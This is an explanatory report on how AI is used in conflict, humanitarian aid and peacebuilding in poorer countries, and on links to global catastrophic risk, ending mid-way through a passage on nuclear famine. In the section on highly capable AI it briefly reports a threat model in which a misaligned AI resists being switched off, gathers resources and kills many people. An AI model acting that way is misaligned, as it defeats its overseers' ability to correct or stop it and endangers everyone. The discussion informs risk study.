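# Using AI to Reduce Conflict and Global Catastrophic Risk in Low- and Middle-Income Countries

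## Conflict, global catastrophe and the AI systems in question

During the civil war in Sudan, which began in April 2023, a relief volunteer checking the solar panels of a dialysis centre had no measuring tape and little hope of a second visit. He used Gemini, Google's AI chatbot, to judge whether shadows would be a problem for the panels, based on photographs and the position of the sun. He took the answer to the engineer in charge, who had already allowed for shadows.

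Ali, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible GenAI Use During Active Armed Conflict*, surveyed volunteers in Sudan's Emergency Response Rooms, a network of more than 26,000 people who run community kitchens, medical relief and other local aid. Of the 89 volunteers who responded, 49 used generative AI in this work, 30 did not and 10 were unsure. Volunteers passed the survey on to people they knew, so these shares can't be generalized to the whole network.

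Governments, UN agencies, charities and volunteers in poorer countries now use AI, or are trying it out, to forecast violence, translate, choose who receives aid, warn of disasters and plan rebuilding. Some also use it in mediation, in which a third party helps disputants seek a settlement they are free to refuse. The International Panel on the Information Environment, a scientific body, reviewed more than 600 studies of AI and peacebuilding. According to the Social Science Research Council's summary, *Artificial Intelligence and Peacebuilding*, the panel saw promise in early warning, online dialogue and crisis mapping, and a danger that AI without safeguards would deepen conflicts. Judging whether these uses make a global catastrophe less likely requires different evidence from judging whether they make wars less likely.

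### Poorer countries and their wars

Low- and middle-income countries are those below the World Bank's high-income threshold. For the year to June 2027, that threshold is a gross national income of $14,375 per person in 2025, according to Our World in Data's *World Bank income groups* (2026). Countries at $1,175 or less are low-income, those above that and up to $4,635 are lower-middle-income, and the rest are upper-middle-income. The group is broad enough to include both South Sudan and India, which has nuclear weapons and a large software industry.

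The labels also depend on the quality of the statistics. The World Bank's *Who moves up and why?* (2026) explains that Togo left the low-income group in July 2026 mainly because census results cut its population estimate by 11.7%, which raised income per head. Ethiopia had no classification in 2024; the Bank can leave a country unclassified when it lacks recent income data. Such gaps also matter for AI, because most of the systems in question learn from records that somebody has to collect.

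The standard counts of armed conflict come from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP) in Sweden. UCDP defines a state-based conflict as a dispute over government or territory in which fighting between two parties, at least one of them a government, kills at least 25 people in a calendar year. A conflict with at least 1,000 battle deaths in a year is classed as a war. Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026) reports 65 state-based conflicts in 2025, the most since the series began in 1946, and 13 wars, the most since 1992. Eight of the conflicts were between states, up from two in 2023. Escalation, a rise in the intensity or scope of violence, has no shared threshold, and each study sets its own.

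Organised violence killed about 244,600 people in 2025, at least 94,700 of them in Russia's war in Ukraine. About 76,500 others died in one-sided violence, meaning attacks on civilians. Deaths in this category rose steeply, mainly because of the massacres at El Fasher in Sudan. *Conflict trends* (Rustad, 2026) uses the same programme's data, places the 65 conflicts in 35 countries and puts the total death toll at more than 255,000. On either figure, the deaths are heavily concentrated. An AI system could therefore help avert a dozen small conflicts and barely change the yearly death toll, so a claim that a tool "reduced conflict" means little without a specified measure, such as the number of conflicts or deaths.

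UNHCR, the UN refugee agency, counted 117.8 million forcibly displaced people at the end of 2025, down from 123.2 million a year earlier, the first fall in a decade. About 68.7 million were inside their own countries and 41.6 million were refugees abroad, according to Africanews' *Number of displaced people worldwide falls for first time in a decade* (2026), which also reports that many of those who went home returned to fragile places under difficult circumstances. According to UNHCR's *Global Trends report 2025* (2026), low- and middle-income countries host 68% of refugees and others in need of international protection, and the least developed countries, a UN list of the poorest, host 26%.

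Humanitarian funding has fallen far faster than the number of displaced people. Devex's *How humanitarian funding collapsed in 2025* reports, using figures from OCHA, the UN's humanitarian office, that donors gave $43.3 billion in 2022, $37 billion in 2024 and $20.5 billion in 2025. OCHA published the 2025 figure in December of that year, so late payments may have raised it slightly.

OCHA's *Global Humanitarian Overview 2026* (2025) asked for $33 billion for 2026, of which it prioritized $23 billion. Press reports disagree on how much arrived. Reuters' *UN raises 2027 aid appeal to $37 billion* (2026) puts the appeal at about 71% funded, while an AFP report in Hürriyet Daily News, *UN appeals for $37 bln for humanitarian aid in 2027* (2026), puts it at 45%. Neither specifies whether its percentage is of the full appeal or the priority portion. If AFP used the full appeal and Reuters the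 priority portion, that would explain most of the difference, because 45% of $33 billion is about 65% of $23 billion.

The UN wants $37 billion for 2027 to help 148 million of the 234 million people who need emergency aid. Aid reached 95 million people in 2026 and missed 31 million in severe need, according to Global Issues' *Humanitarians seek $37 billion for aid operations in 2027* (2026). Shortages on this scale help explain why aid agencies are interested in AI. The International Rescue Committee's *How the IRC is using AI to reach more people in crisis* presents the charity's 20 AI projects as a way to reach more people, faster, while aid falls.

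### What counts as a global catastrophe

A global catastrophic risk is the risk of an event that does severe harm on a worldwide scale, such as a nuclear war or an extreme pandemic. Researchers have not agreed on how severe the harm must be. *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk* (Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke, 2023) starts from an early definition by Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković, under which 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in economic losses would count even if some region escaped unharmed, while 10,000 deaths might not. That definition leaves a wide range between those death tolls unclassified. The paper uses a threshold of one million deaths, occurring within a span of minutes to several years and across at least several regions of the world.

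The choice of definition affects which wars count as global catastrophes. A conflict that killed two million people on three continents would qualify under the lower threshold but fall into the gap left by the older definition. However, all organised violence worldwide in 2025 killed only about a quarter as many people as even the lower threshold requires, and a war confined to one region fails the geographical test however many people it kills. A war in a poorer country therefore affects global catastrophic risk mostly through what it might trigger, such as a clash between nuclear-armed states.

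### The AI systems

The systems in use fall into three kinds, which differ in what they learn from and in what they produce.

Statistical forecasting models find patterns in past records, such as conflict deaths, rainfall or food prices, and use them to calculate how likely an event is in a given place and period. The same methods can estimate present conditions where nobody has run a survey. Ali and colleagues describe HungerMap LIVE, a World Food Programme system that monitors food insecurity in near-real time in more than 50 countries.

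Image and sensor models learn from labelled examples to recognise things in satellite pictures or phone signals, such as a collapsed roof or a crowd on the move. The World Food Programme and Google Research built one called SKAI, which finds damaged buildings and was used after the 2022 floods in Pakistan. The UN Development Programme has applied its own tool, RAPIDA, to the 2026 earthquakes in Venezuela and to cyclones in Madagascar. *Humanitarians look to put the AI in aid*, an AFP report published by Geo News in July 2026, describes a UN project that uses anonymised mobile phone records to see where people are fleeing during a disaster.

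Large language models learn from an enormous body of writing to predict the next piece of text, and with further training they can answer questions, translate and draft documents. The Sudanese volunteers use chatbots built on these models to organise proposals and write up projects. UNHCR has built a legal assistant of this general type for lawyers who represent refugees.

In poor or war-torn places, it matters a good deal whether a language model is open-weight and how well it works in local languages. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can run or alter it, offline if necessary. Only 44.9% of the volunteers in the Sudanese survey reported sufficiently stable internet access. Models tend to do worse in low-resource languages, which have little digital text or speech to learn from, and only about half of the volunteers agreed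 that generative AI understands local words, places and context in Sudan.

A language model becomes an agent when a developer connects it to other software. Its output can then start a web search, send an email or change a database entry. The result goes back into the model, which produces the next step, and this repeats until the task is finished. The volunteers in Sudan described a simpler use, in which a person asks a question, reads the answer and decides what to do.

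All three kinds of system were in field use by late 2026, though the evidence for the third mainly concerns chatbots and assistants. Driverless aid vehicles had not reached field use. The World Food Programme is preparing a remote-controlled amphibious truck that relies partly on AI. It is due for a field trial in Uganda in 2028, after tests in Germany. The engineer coordinating the project told AFP that a human has to stay in control because no algorithm could safely handle a truck in a desperately hungry crowd.

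### How to read an accuracy figure

Suppose a model covers 100 districts and violence breaks out in 10 of them. The model flags 20 districts, including 8 of the 10 where violence breaks out. Its precision, the share of flagged districts that turn violent, is 8 out of 20, or 40%. Its recall, the share of violent districts that it flags, is 8 out of 10, or 80%.

Plain accuracy is much less informative. This model classified 86 of the 100 districts correctly, but a useless model that never raised an alarm would have classified 90 correctly. The problem gets worse as events become rarer, and outbreaks of war are rare.

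Improving one of the two better measures usually worsens the other. If the operator lowers the threshold for an alarm, the model catches more real events but also raises more false alarms. The best balance depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. A needless delivery of seed costs some money, while a needless evacuation or troop deployment may lead to deaths.

Aid agencies call the choice of which people or places receive aid "targeting". Exclusion error is the share of people who should have received aid but did not, which equals one minus recall. A targeting model with a recall of 80% therefore has an exclusion error of 20%.

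### Conflict sensitivity

An accurate tool can still make a conflict worse. The idea that aid can do so owes much to the economist Mary Anderson's book *Do No Harm* (1999), which drew on aid agencies' experience in war zones. Anderson argued that every society at war contains things that divide its groups and things that still connect them, such as a market, a shared water source or a school. Aid brings in resources that strengthen one or the other. Food deepens the division if it goes to one side's villages, or if militias steal and sell it. A well that two communities have to maintain together may strengthen the connection between them. Anderson thought withholding aid also does harm, so she did not conclude that agencies should stay away.

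Practitioners now call the resulting rule conflict sensitivity. It requires anyone who acts in a divided society to check whether the action deepens or eases its divisions. The rule applies to software as well as food aid. One volunteer told Ali and colleagues of a period in Sudan when "having a phone was itself a crime", because armed men searched phones for signs of support for the other side. A service that reached people through their phones would have endangered them there simply by requiring them to have a phone. Another volunteer pointed out that many people in the northwest, near Chad, do not understand Arabic. An Arabic-only chatbot would serve their neighbours but not them, and people notice that sort of difference in a war along ethnic lines.

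Dual use means that the same tool or dataset can be used for protection and for attack or repression. For example, an aid agency can use a map of where displaced people have gathered to direct food trucks, and a militia can use the same map to find targets.

### Three claims that need separate evidence

Advocates of AI for peace and relief often fail to distinguish three claims. The most modest is that a tool's output is accurate, whether that output is a forecast, a damage map or a translation. Researchers can test this against records withheld from the model or against on-site inspections. Much of the published evidence concerns this claim because such evidence is the easiest to get.

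The claim that using the tool reduces conflict or loss is a bigger one, because somebody has to act on the output in time and do better than they would have without it. Governments and agencies often fail to act on warnings that reach them early enough, which specialists call the warning-response gap. One attempt to close it is anticipatory action, in which donors agree in advance to release aid when a disaster is forecast, before it strikes. To show that any of this cut losses, an evaluator needs a comparison, such as similar villages without the tool, ideally chosen at random. At the dialysis centre in Sudan, for example, Gemini's assessment of the shadows may well have been sound, but the engineer had already accounted for them and would probably have treated the panels the same way without it.

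The boldest claim is that reducing conflict or loss in poorer countries lowers the risk of a global catastrophe. No trial can test that directly, because such catastrophes are too rare. The case has to rest on history, on the routes by which local harm might become global, and on a judgement of how far a particular tool blocks one of those routes. It also has to account for any risks the technology adds. A forecasting system that prevents a few local wars would not lower the overall risk if the same technology made a nuclear crisis even slightly harder to control.

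## Four views of what AI can do for peace and safety in poorer countries

People who work on AI in poorer countries disagree more about what keeps those countries poor, violent or exposed to disaster than about the software. Aid agencies point to shortages of staff and money, and hope AI will stretch both. Many mediators think peace depends on relationships between enemies, which software can support but cannot form. Some development researchers blame rulers and institutions. Others, many of them African, worry most about advanced AI itself, which a few companies in richer countries and China are building with little input from anyone else.

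### AI multiplies scarce capacity

The fullest recent statement of the aid agencies' case comes from Annan (2026), in *I’m a humanitarian leader who’s all in on AI. Here’s why*. Jeannie Annan heads research and innovation at the International Rescue Committee (IRC), and her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. More people need help than agencies can reach, and governments are cutting the money.
2. Many of the people whom agencies miss will die of preventable causes.
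3. AI allows the same staff and money to reach more people, sooner.
4. Agencies can find AI's errors by testing it first, and human review can stop most of them from reaching people in crisis.
5. So agencies should adopt AI wherever it passes such tests, because holding back costs lives.

Most of the evidence for the gain in reach is about cost. In Nigeria, the IRC's AI mentor for teachers works through WhatsApp and is on course to reach nearly a million children by the end of 2026, at an estimated $0.20 per child. That figure doesn't show whether the children learn more. In Somalia, the IRC plans to use satellite images to find children whom census-takers missed, so that health workers can vaccinate them. The IRC estimates that the system could find 10 to 20% more children and cut the cost per child by 25%, but the pilots had not begun when Annan wrote.

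The most informative test was of an assistant for Signpost, the IRC's online information service for people in crisis. For six months, moderators and protection officers in Greece, Italy, El Salvador and Kenya scored whether its answers were safe, centred on the client and sensitive to trauma. The share that passed rose from 52% to 77%, and staff reported working about 70% faster. Nearly one answer in four still failed, so the IRC has a person check every response and keeps the most sensitive questions away from the model.

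Human review also limits the gain. If "70% faster" means 1.7 times as many answers, a moderator who used to handle 10 questions in a shift now handles 17, and has to catch about four bad drafts among them. That is a large improvement for an agency short of money, but the service can still grow only as fast as it finds moderators. Removing the moderators would lift that limit, but about one in four people would then get a faulty answer.

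Agencies that make this argument also want money for the tools. Before a UN summit in July, the International Rescue Committee (2026) said it would press technology companies and philanthropists to fund AI for refugees. The Star's *AI could help scale humanitarian responses* (2024) reported that the charity hoped to share its systems with other aid groups for free if it decided the systems worked.

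None of these projects aims to prevent a war. If all of Annan's premises hold, AI saves lives during and after violence, but it doesn't follow that AI makes violence rarer.

### AI should assist people who keep the judgement

Mediators want help with some of their work too, but they are more particular about which parts. The conflict-resolution group Dialogue Action began consulting mediators, officials, academics and technology companies in early 2024. Dialogue Action's *Peacebuilding & AI* (2025) sets out what it heard, and many peace institutes reason in a similar way:

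1. Wars end when enemies change how they deal with one another, which takes long, personal contact.
2. AI can read far more material than a mediation team can, and can suggest options that nobody at the table has thought of.
3. AI cannot form the relationships, and a process that revolves around the technology may damage them.
4. So AI should do limited tasks within a process that people run, and the people affected should help to design it.

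Participants had in mind tasks such as analysing what drives a conflict, helping the parties to a dialogue understand each other, and monitoring a ceasefire. They were wary of asking a computer for the best settlement. According to Dialogue Action, parties to a war rarely decide by simply weighing gains against losses, so a settlement that looks good to outsiders may not address why people are willing to die for the cause.

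Julie Hawke, who works for the peacebuilding organisation Build Up, goes further in an essay for the Kroc Institute at the University of Notre Dame. She would have practitioners start with a peace process they know to be sound, then decide where, if anywhere, an AI tool belongs in it. This would put AI in the loop, whereas the usual advice is to keep a "human in the loop", meaning that a person checks the model's work at key stages.

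She illustrates the difference with software that detects hate speech. A developer could train it on invented examples, write the definitions without consulting anyone and have a language model check the results. The product might work quickly, but the people at risk would have no say in what counts as hate speech. Build Up instead trained a detector with Sudanese practitioners, who argued over the definitions as the language of the war changed. Partners on a similar project in Kenya were sceptical at first but came to regard the tool as their own. Neither example includes an accuracy figure, so they support the claim about ownership better than any claim about performance.

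Hezron Ochiel's analysis of chatbots gives some reason to worry about whose knowledge they draw on. He checked 1,083 citations that ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Perplexity gave when answering humanitarian questions about ten African countries. According to allAfrica's *When AI Explains African Crises, Local Knowledge Is Barely Visible* (2026), 5.5% came from organisations based in the country concerned and 68.8% from UN agencies or other multilateral bodies. The answers may still have been correct, and UN reports often draw on local work. But a mediator who relied on the chatbots would mostly learn how international institutions describe the war.

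Some aid veterans hold the same view about relief. In *Should we trust AI with humanitarian aid?*, Kapila (2026) accepts that AI can make deliveries more efficient but denies that anyone can program it to make moral choices.

### Information is seldom what is missing

Annan and the mediators both assume that better information or faster work would do a lot of good. Jamie Elsey and Ruby Emerson doubt this, at least for long-run development. Rethink Priorities' *What Do Increasing AI Capabilities Mean For Global Health and Development?* (2026), which they wrote, relies on the idea of a binding constraint: the obstacle that holds a country back most, so that removing others achieves little until somebody deals with it. Their argument has this structure:

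1. AI is best at relieving constraints that consist of missing knowledge, such as a missing diagnosis or weather forecast.
2. In many poorer countries, the binding constraint is more likely to be how rulers behave, what the state can do or whether the country can sell to the world.
3. AI will not reform rulers who live off their people, and it may strengthen them.
4. AI may also close the route by which poor countries have most reliably become richer.
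5. So the gains from AI in health and farming, though real, may matter less than the damage it does elsewhere.

Elsey and Emerson reach this conclusion by looking at AI through three schools of thought in development economics.

**Geography.** Economists in this tradition stress the economic harm done by heat, disease, poor soil and distance from the sea. Income per head in the tropics was about 70% of the level in temperate countries in 1820 and 25% in 1992. AI looks most useful for these problems. Neglected tropical diseases account for about 12% of the world's disease burden but receive less than 1% of research spending, and AI could shorten the search for drugs and vaccines. It could also speed up the breeding of drought-resistant crops and improve weather forecasts in the tropics, where they are less accurate. In earlier research, Rethink Priorities found that weather services delivered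 by text message had raised yields in sub-Saharan Africa by as much as 66%.

But a diagnosis helps little if the clinic doesn't have the drug. A tool can also improve lives without making an economy much more productive. M-Pesa, the mobile payment service in East Africa, reduced poverty and helped families get through bad times, but the evidence that mobile money raised overall productivity is much weaker.

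**Institutions.** The economists Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson distinguish inclusive institutions, which protect property broadly and restrain the powerful, from extractive ones, which concentrate power and reward those who hold it. Under inclusive institutions, AI can help a government collect taxes or detect fraud. Under extractive ones, software may identify a powerful landowner who owes tax, but nobody will make him pay. Elsey and Emerson warn that such a government may appear to reform without actually doing so.

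They also expect AI to change what rulers need from their citizens. Surveilling people and controlling information may become cheaper than winning their support with schools and roads. Demand for minerals may enrich governments that are already unaccountable. In the past, many elites improved schooling and public services because they needed productive workers, and they will have less reason to do so if machines do the work. Skilled people may then leave, including some of those best able to fix these problems.

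**Trade.** Factories have been the most dependable way out of poverty, from Britain's industrial revolution to South Korea and Taiwan. Manufacturing productivity in poor countries has tended to catch up with the leading countries even where government was bad, so those countries also had a chance to grow through exports. If AI makes production cheap in rich countries, companies will have less reason to move it to places with low wages. AI also threatens jobs in call centres, data entry and simple programming, which had looked like an alternative to factory work. More than 90% of the computing capacity for the most advanced AI is in the United States and China, so most of the profits are likely to go there.

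An optimistic forecast therefore holds only if geography is the main constraint, AI does not make institutions much worse, and the manufacturing route stays open or another replaces it. Elsey and Emerson doubt each of these conditions. They advise funders to invest in AI for public administration only where the government has shown political will, and to pay for delivery systems as well as the tools.

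Their argument is strong on the history of development but weaker on AI, because they mostly have to predict how it will affect governments and trade. Their three conditions are also about poor countries catching up with rich ones, not about saving lives. They still favour diagnostic tools and disaster warnings, which can relieve suffering even where institutions aren't especially good. They leave out superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), which might change the economics entirely.

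Hawke extends the argument to war. She writes that early-warning systems fail because nobody has the political will to act, not because data are lacking. A government planning to attack its own citizens will not call off the attack just because a model correctly predicted it.

Information is sometimes missing, however, and the shortage may be getting worse. Heilprin (2026) reports in *Aid cuts erode humanitarian data as U.N. seeks $8B* that cuts threaten monitoring systems, needs assessments and institutional records while agencies struggle to identify the people in greatest need. This is evidence against the claim that information is seldom the problem, but it does not clearly support using AI, because forecasting models learn from the same records that agencies can no longer afford to collect.

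### The politics built into peace technology

A tool can also supply the wrong kind of information. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Can AI bring peace to the Middle East?* (2024) examines products whose makers built a disputed theory of peace into the software.

The charity Conflict Dynamics International made Akord.ai, a chatbot for young Sudanese who want to contribute to peacebuilding but know little about earlier talks. It draws on 1,500 documents about Sudan, especially past peace agreements. Its recommendations reflect the charity's method, which relies on power-sharing and compromise. Jonas Horner, who has worked on Sudanese negotiations, told the Bureau that armed groups "fighting their way to the table" to gain a share of power helped cause the present war. A chatbot that learns from past agreements tends to recommend approaches that have failed, and the Bureau says Akord.ai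 gives only shallow answers about why they failed.

Project Didi, an Israeli startup, looks for "moments of ripeness", when both sides of a conflict lose confidence in victory and see a way out. It first trained a model on language from the years before the 1998 Good Friday Agreement, which ended most of the fighting in Northern Ireland, and then adapted it to the war in Gaza. By late 2024 the company was not yet using its Palestinian model, because language models worked less well in Arabic and it had gathered less Palestinian news. The company's own theory is that both sides have to be ready at similar times, so even an accurate model of Israeli opinion cannot identify such a moment by itself.

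The Bureau criticises CulturePulse most. The company's co-founder claimed 95% accuracy in predicting human behaviour, but nobody can tell whether that is impressive without knowing what the company's model had to predict and how often a simple guess would have been right. The UN Development Programme paid the company $113,000 for an exploratory model of the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, but told the Bureau that it had not used the company's technology and that the war had halted the analysis.

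Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist interviewed by the Bureau, warned that people tend to trust automated systems too much and make important decisions based on their output. This is a difficulty for mediators who hope to keep making the judgements themselves, because a human reviewer offers little protection if he approves whatever appears on the screen. Still, the experts the Bureau consulted saw some value in tools that give more people access to information about a peace process. Akord.ai's head of AI innovation agreed that nobody should depend entirely on the tool.

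### Advanced AI as the danger

All of this concerns what people do with AI that already exists. Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024), in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, are more concerned with what companies will build next. They wrote for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank. By "highly capable AI" they mean systems that do economically valuable work at least as well as people and can pursue long-term goals with little or no supervision. They expected such systems within five to ten years. "Global South" is their term for more than 130 mostly poorer countries, excluding China. They argue in these steps:

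1. Leading companies are trying to build highly capable AI, and more data and computing power are bringing it closer.
2. Governments, businesses and armed groups almost everywhere will adopt it, whoever builds it.
3. Weak institutions, frequent wars, dependence on cheap labour and high trust in technology will make many of its harms worse in the Global South.
4. Domestic rules cannot keep those harms out.
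5. So Global South countries should try to influence the technology now, while companies are still developing it.

The paper describes six harms. It warns, much as Elsey and Emerson do, that automation could destroy the advantage of cheap labour. It also warns that an army that sends machines loses fewer soldiers, so its leaders face less anger at home for starting a war. Autonomous weapons could also allow small groups to mount large attacks, and a mistake by one automated system could set off a rapid exchange of strikes. Abungu and colleagues address the objection that poorer countries lack the expertise and computing power for such weapons. They reply that foreign governments already arm factions in these countries' wars, that smugglers and commercial sellers can also supply the weapons, and that prices will fall.

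Another harm is lasting dictatorship. Autocrats have always depended on soldiers and police who might refuse an order or turn on them. An AI system under its owner's control would be less likely to do either.

The argument about manipulation is weaker. Surveys do find more trust in AI in countries such as Brazil, India and South Africa than in richer ones. But Abungu and colleagues also infer, from research on who believes misinformation, that people with less schooling will be easier for AI to manipulate. Believing a false claim about science is different from being manipulated by an AI system that uses information about one's habits and fears.

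On culture, they argue that companies train models largely on Western material and then adjust them to Western evaluators' preferences. They think further training on local data would leave the underlying values mostly unchanged.

The gravest harm is mass death from misalignment, where an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend. In a mild case, a system wins a game by exploiting a glitch. A much more capable system might resist being switched off or gather resources, since both are useful for almost any goal. It could kill very many people, at worst everyone. This would threaten rich countries as much as poor ones, but Abungu and colleagues consider it especially unjust to people in the Global South, who would die from a technology that others built mainly for their own benefit.

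They have practical doubts about domestic rules. People can get around a national block with a virtual private network, which hides their location, and the data centres that run the models may be abroad. Regulators also lack money and expertise. As of late 2024, Abungu and colleagues knew of no Global South regulator that had investigated the use of AI in its country.

Newer figures suggest that such countries are writing rules faster than they implement them. The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) covers 135 countries. Those in the Global South average 27 points out of 100, compared with 55 in the Global North. Of the 306 new cases in which a national framework covers one of the index's topics, 203 are in the Global South. For active frameworks there, however, the researchers found evidence of implementation in only 45% of cases.

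There is much less evidence for the hope that poorer countries can change what the leading companies build. Abungu and colleagues recommend expert study groups, policies specifically for highly capable AI, and coalitions to pressure the companies and Western governments, but they don't explain why the companies would give way. *Priorities for Africa* (Tombe, 2026) finds that African states are more exposed to AI's harms and have little influence over how others govern it. *The AI safety conversation is missing 1.4 billion people*, by an organiser of AI safety courses in Nigeria, adds that African delegations enter international negotiations with little technical capacity.

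Abungu and colleagues ask for serious attention to highly capable AI, but they do not rank it above hunger or war. Anyone who concludes that AI safety should come first would also need to show that highly capable AI threatens more harm than those problems do, or that the chance to act on it will pass sooner.

African researchers disagree about which AI risks deserve attention. Orembo (2026), in *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*, distinguishes the risks of a model, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, from the risks of deploying it in a particular society. A credit-scoring system that shuts out informal workers, or a welfare system that allows no appeal, can do serious harm even if the underlying model passes every laboratory test. Orembo accepts that the risks from advanced models are legitimate concerns, but says international bodies measure these and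 neglect the risks of deployment. She proposes a regional safety institute under the African Union. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025) makes a similar proposal and calls for tests in at least 25 African languages.

### What the Panel's review found

The review of about 600 documents by the International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE) has findings that each camp can cite. The Panel saw promise in early warning, dialogue and crisis mapping, and it also expects generative AI to help with training, negotiation and mental health, according to IPIE's *The Double-Edged Sword of AI in Peacebuilding* (2025). But the same technologies can spread falsehoods, deepen polarization and help governments watch and repress civilians. In an unhealthy information environment, even a sophisticated tool may make a conflict worse.

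The Panel concludes that the effect of AI depends on the wider political and economic system, which is close to Elsey and Emerson's position. But its recommendations are closer to the mediators'. It calls for design guided from the start by human rights and the principle of doing no harm, smaller language models that suit local conditions, and openness about tools that could serve repression.

The number of documents makes the evidence sound stronger than it is. The 600 include policy reports and case studies as well as peer-reviewed articles, and a case study usually cannot show what would have happened without the tool. In *AI: Hope or Hazard for Peace?*, Slachmuijlder (2025), an adviser to the peacebuilding organisation Search for Common Ground, reads the review as showing that the main obstacle is adoption, not a lack of evidence. She lists real barriers, including unreliable electricity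 and pilots that end when the donor leaves. But the Panel also asks funders to support evidence-based projects and to publish data on failures as well as successes, which suggests that the evidence is not yet good enough.

### Where the views agree and where they part

Annan and the mediators barely disagree about present practice, since the IRC has a person check every answer. They would disagree more if the assistant became reliable enough to work alone. Annan's reasoning implies that keeping reviewers who added little safety would then lead to more deaths, because the service could reach fewer people. Hawke would still object to the assistant working alone in a peace process, because people need to take part in the process, not just receive accurate answers.

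Annan and Rethink Priorities can both be right, because saving a child this year is a different goal from making a country richer in thirty years. But the two goals compete for money, and a donor who accepts Elsey and Emerson's argument would spend less on new tools and more on clinics, regulators and trade policy.

Elsey and Emerson share some of Abungu and colleagues' fears, particularly about surveillance and automation. They focus more on how governments and funders use AI, while Abungu and colleagues also want to change what companies build.

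The hardest practical conflict is between adopting AI quickly and governing it first. Few poor countries have many officials who understand AI, so time spent buying systems leaves less for negotiating safety rules. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (2026) examined 35 official statements and the AI strategies of twelve African countries and the African Union, and found that governments put adoption ahead of governance. Annan's argument favours roughly the same order, but she insists on testing, which the governments' approach lacks.

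Values explain part of the disagreement. The rest depends on questions of fact:

1. Can a war or disaster in a poorer country lead to a global catastrophe? If it rarely can, the case for AI in relief and mediation rests almost entirely on the lives it saves locally. Abungu's fear of misaligned AI would remain.
2. Do conflict forecasts beat a simple guess that next month will resemble this one, and does anyone act on them? Supporters of early warning need both to be true. Hawke doubts that governments will act.
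3. Does AI help mediators reach settlements that last, or does it mainly save them time?
4. How well do language models work in the languages of people at war, and do they describe the same war differently in each?
5. When AI helps decide who receives aid, do agencies miss fewer of the people who need it than they did with older methods?
6. Do earlier disaster warnings and faster damage maps reduce deaths and losses, or does help still arrive too late?
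7. How much do surveillance, military AI and the demand for minerals add to the danger, and would they have grown just as fast if aid agencies and peacebuilders had never used AI?
8. Do human review, local control and similar safeguards still work when staff are tired, money is short and a government wants the data?

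## Whether a war or disaster in a poorer country can become a global catastrophe

A local war can become a global catastrophe, as Maas and colleagues define the term, only if it sets off something that spreads, such as a nuclear famine, a pandemic or a war between great powers.

### India and Pakistan in May 2025

India and Pakistan are both middle-income countries with nuclear weapons. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2026) estimates that India had 190 warheads and Pakistan 170 in January 2026. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) adds that India may now occasionally keep a few warheads mounted on missiles in peacetime.

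On 22 April 2025, gunmen killed 26 tourists at Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan and struck nine sites there on 7 May. The Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025), by the political scientist Christopher Clary, reconstructs the conflict. India had avoided military targets to show restraint, and Pakistan appears to have shot down as many as four Indian aircraft within hours. Both governments could have claimed success and stopped, but Pakistan's leaders apparently thought they had not yet done enough to deter another Indian attack.

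Over the next two nights, Pakistan appears to have sent waves of drones into India, and India responded with drone attacks on Pakistani air defences. Pakistan publicly denied sending the drones, so India's response looked to many Pakistanis like new aggression. On the night of 9–10 May, India hit at least 11 sites, including an airbase little more than a kilometre from the offices that plan Pakistan's nuclear forces. Pakistan fired conventionally armed ballistic missiles at India for the first time.

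Much less is known about how the fighting stopped. On 8 May, US Vice President JD Vance called the war "fundamentally none of our business". The next day, he telephoned India's prime minister after receiving intelligence that officials described to CNN as alarming. Nobody has published what it showed. Clary considers two possibilities: preparations to launch conventional missiles, or a change in the readiness of Pakistan's nuclear forces.

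On the morning of 10 May, Pakistan's military announced a meeting of the authority that controls its nuclear weapons. Three hours later, the defence minister denied that a meeting was scheduled. Meanwhile, US Secretary of State Marco Rubio was talking to Pakistan's army chief and India's foreign minister. That afternoon, the two armies' heads of operations used an existing hotline to agree a ceasefire.

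President Trump credited American mediation for the ceasefire, while India insisted that the two armies had agreed to it themselves. Clary writes that the United States played a major role in the final hours. The Arms Control Association's *Ceasefire Halts India, Pakistan Missile Exchange* names China, Iran, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom among the other governments that pressed for a ceasefire.

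Fewer than 200 people died, and the two governments made fewer open nuclear threats than in many of their earlier crises. It is hard to judge how close such crises come to nuclear war, partly because the people involved disagree. Mike Pompeo, a former US secretary of state, wrote that in 2019 an Indian counterpart had feared Pakistan was preparing nuclear weapons. A former Indian envoy to Pakistan replied that Pompeo had exaggerated both the danger and his own part in ending it, according to the BBC's *How backchannels and US mediators pulled India and Pakistan back*.

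India and Pakistan went through at least six crises between 1990 and 2025 without using a nuclear weapon. This record is weaker evidence of safety than it may seem, because even if each crisis had carried a 10% chance of nuclear use, the chance of getting through all six without it would have been about 50%.

Nuclear weapons may also make small wars more likely, because limited strikes look safer when each side is confident that the other will not start a nuclear war. *Can Full Spectrum Deterrence Keep Up The Strategic Equilibrium In South Asia?* (The Friday Times, 2026) applies this idea, known as the stability–instability paradox, to India and Pakistan. *India–Pakistan ceasefire remains shaky, with relations unlikely to return to status quo* (Chatham House, 2025) predicted that the risk of fighting would persist without political talks. *One year after their brief war, how close are India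 and Pakistan* (Bhatnagar, 2026) found that trust between them was still low in June 2026.

A better forecast would probably not have prevented the May fighting. Most observers expected India to retaliate after Pahalgam, and Pakistan had already moved people out of likely targets. The two governments had more trouble understanding each other once the shooting began. False reports, including a rumour that India had hit a nuclear storage site, made this harder. An AI tool that helped officials check such reports, or helped intermediaries pass messages accurately, would address this problem.

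### From nuclear war to famine

A nuclear war between India and Pakistan would kill tens of millions of people directly. Whether it would also cause a worldwide famine depends largely on soot. In 2022, a team of climate, crop and fishery scientists modelled the following sequence:

1. Bombs set cities on fire, and the fires carry soot into the stratosphere, above the rain that would otherwise wash it out.
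2. Sunlight heats the soot, which rises further, spreads around the world and stays up for years.
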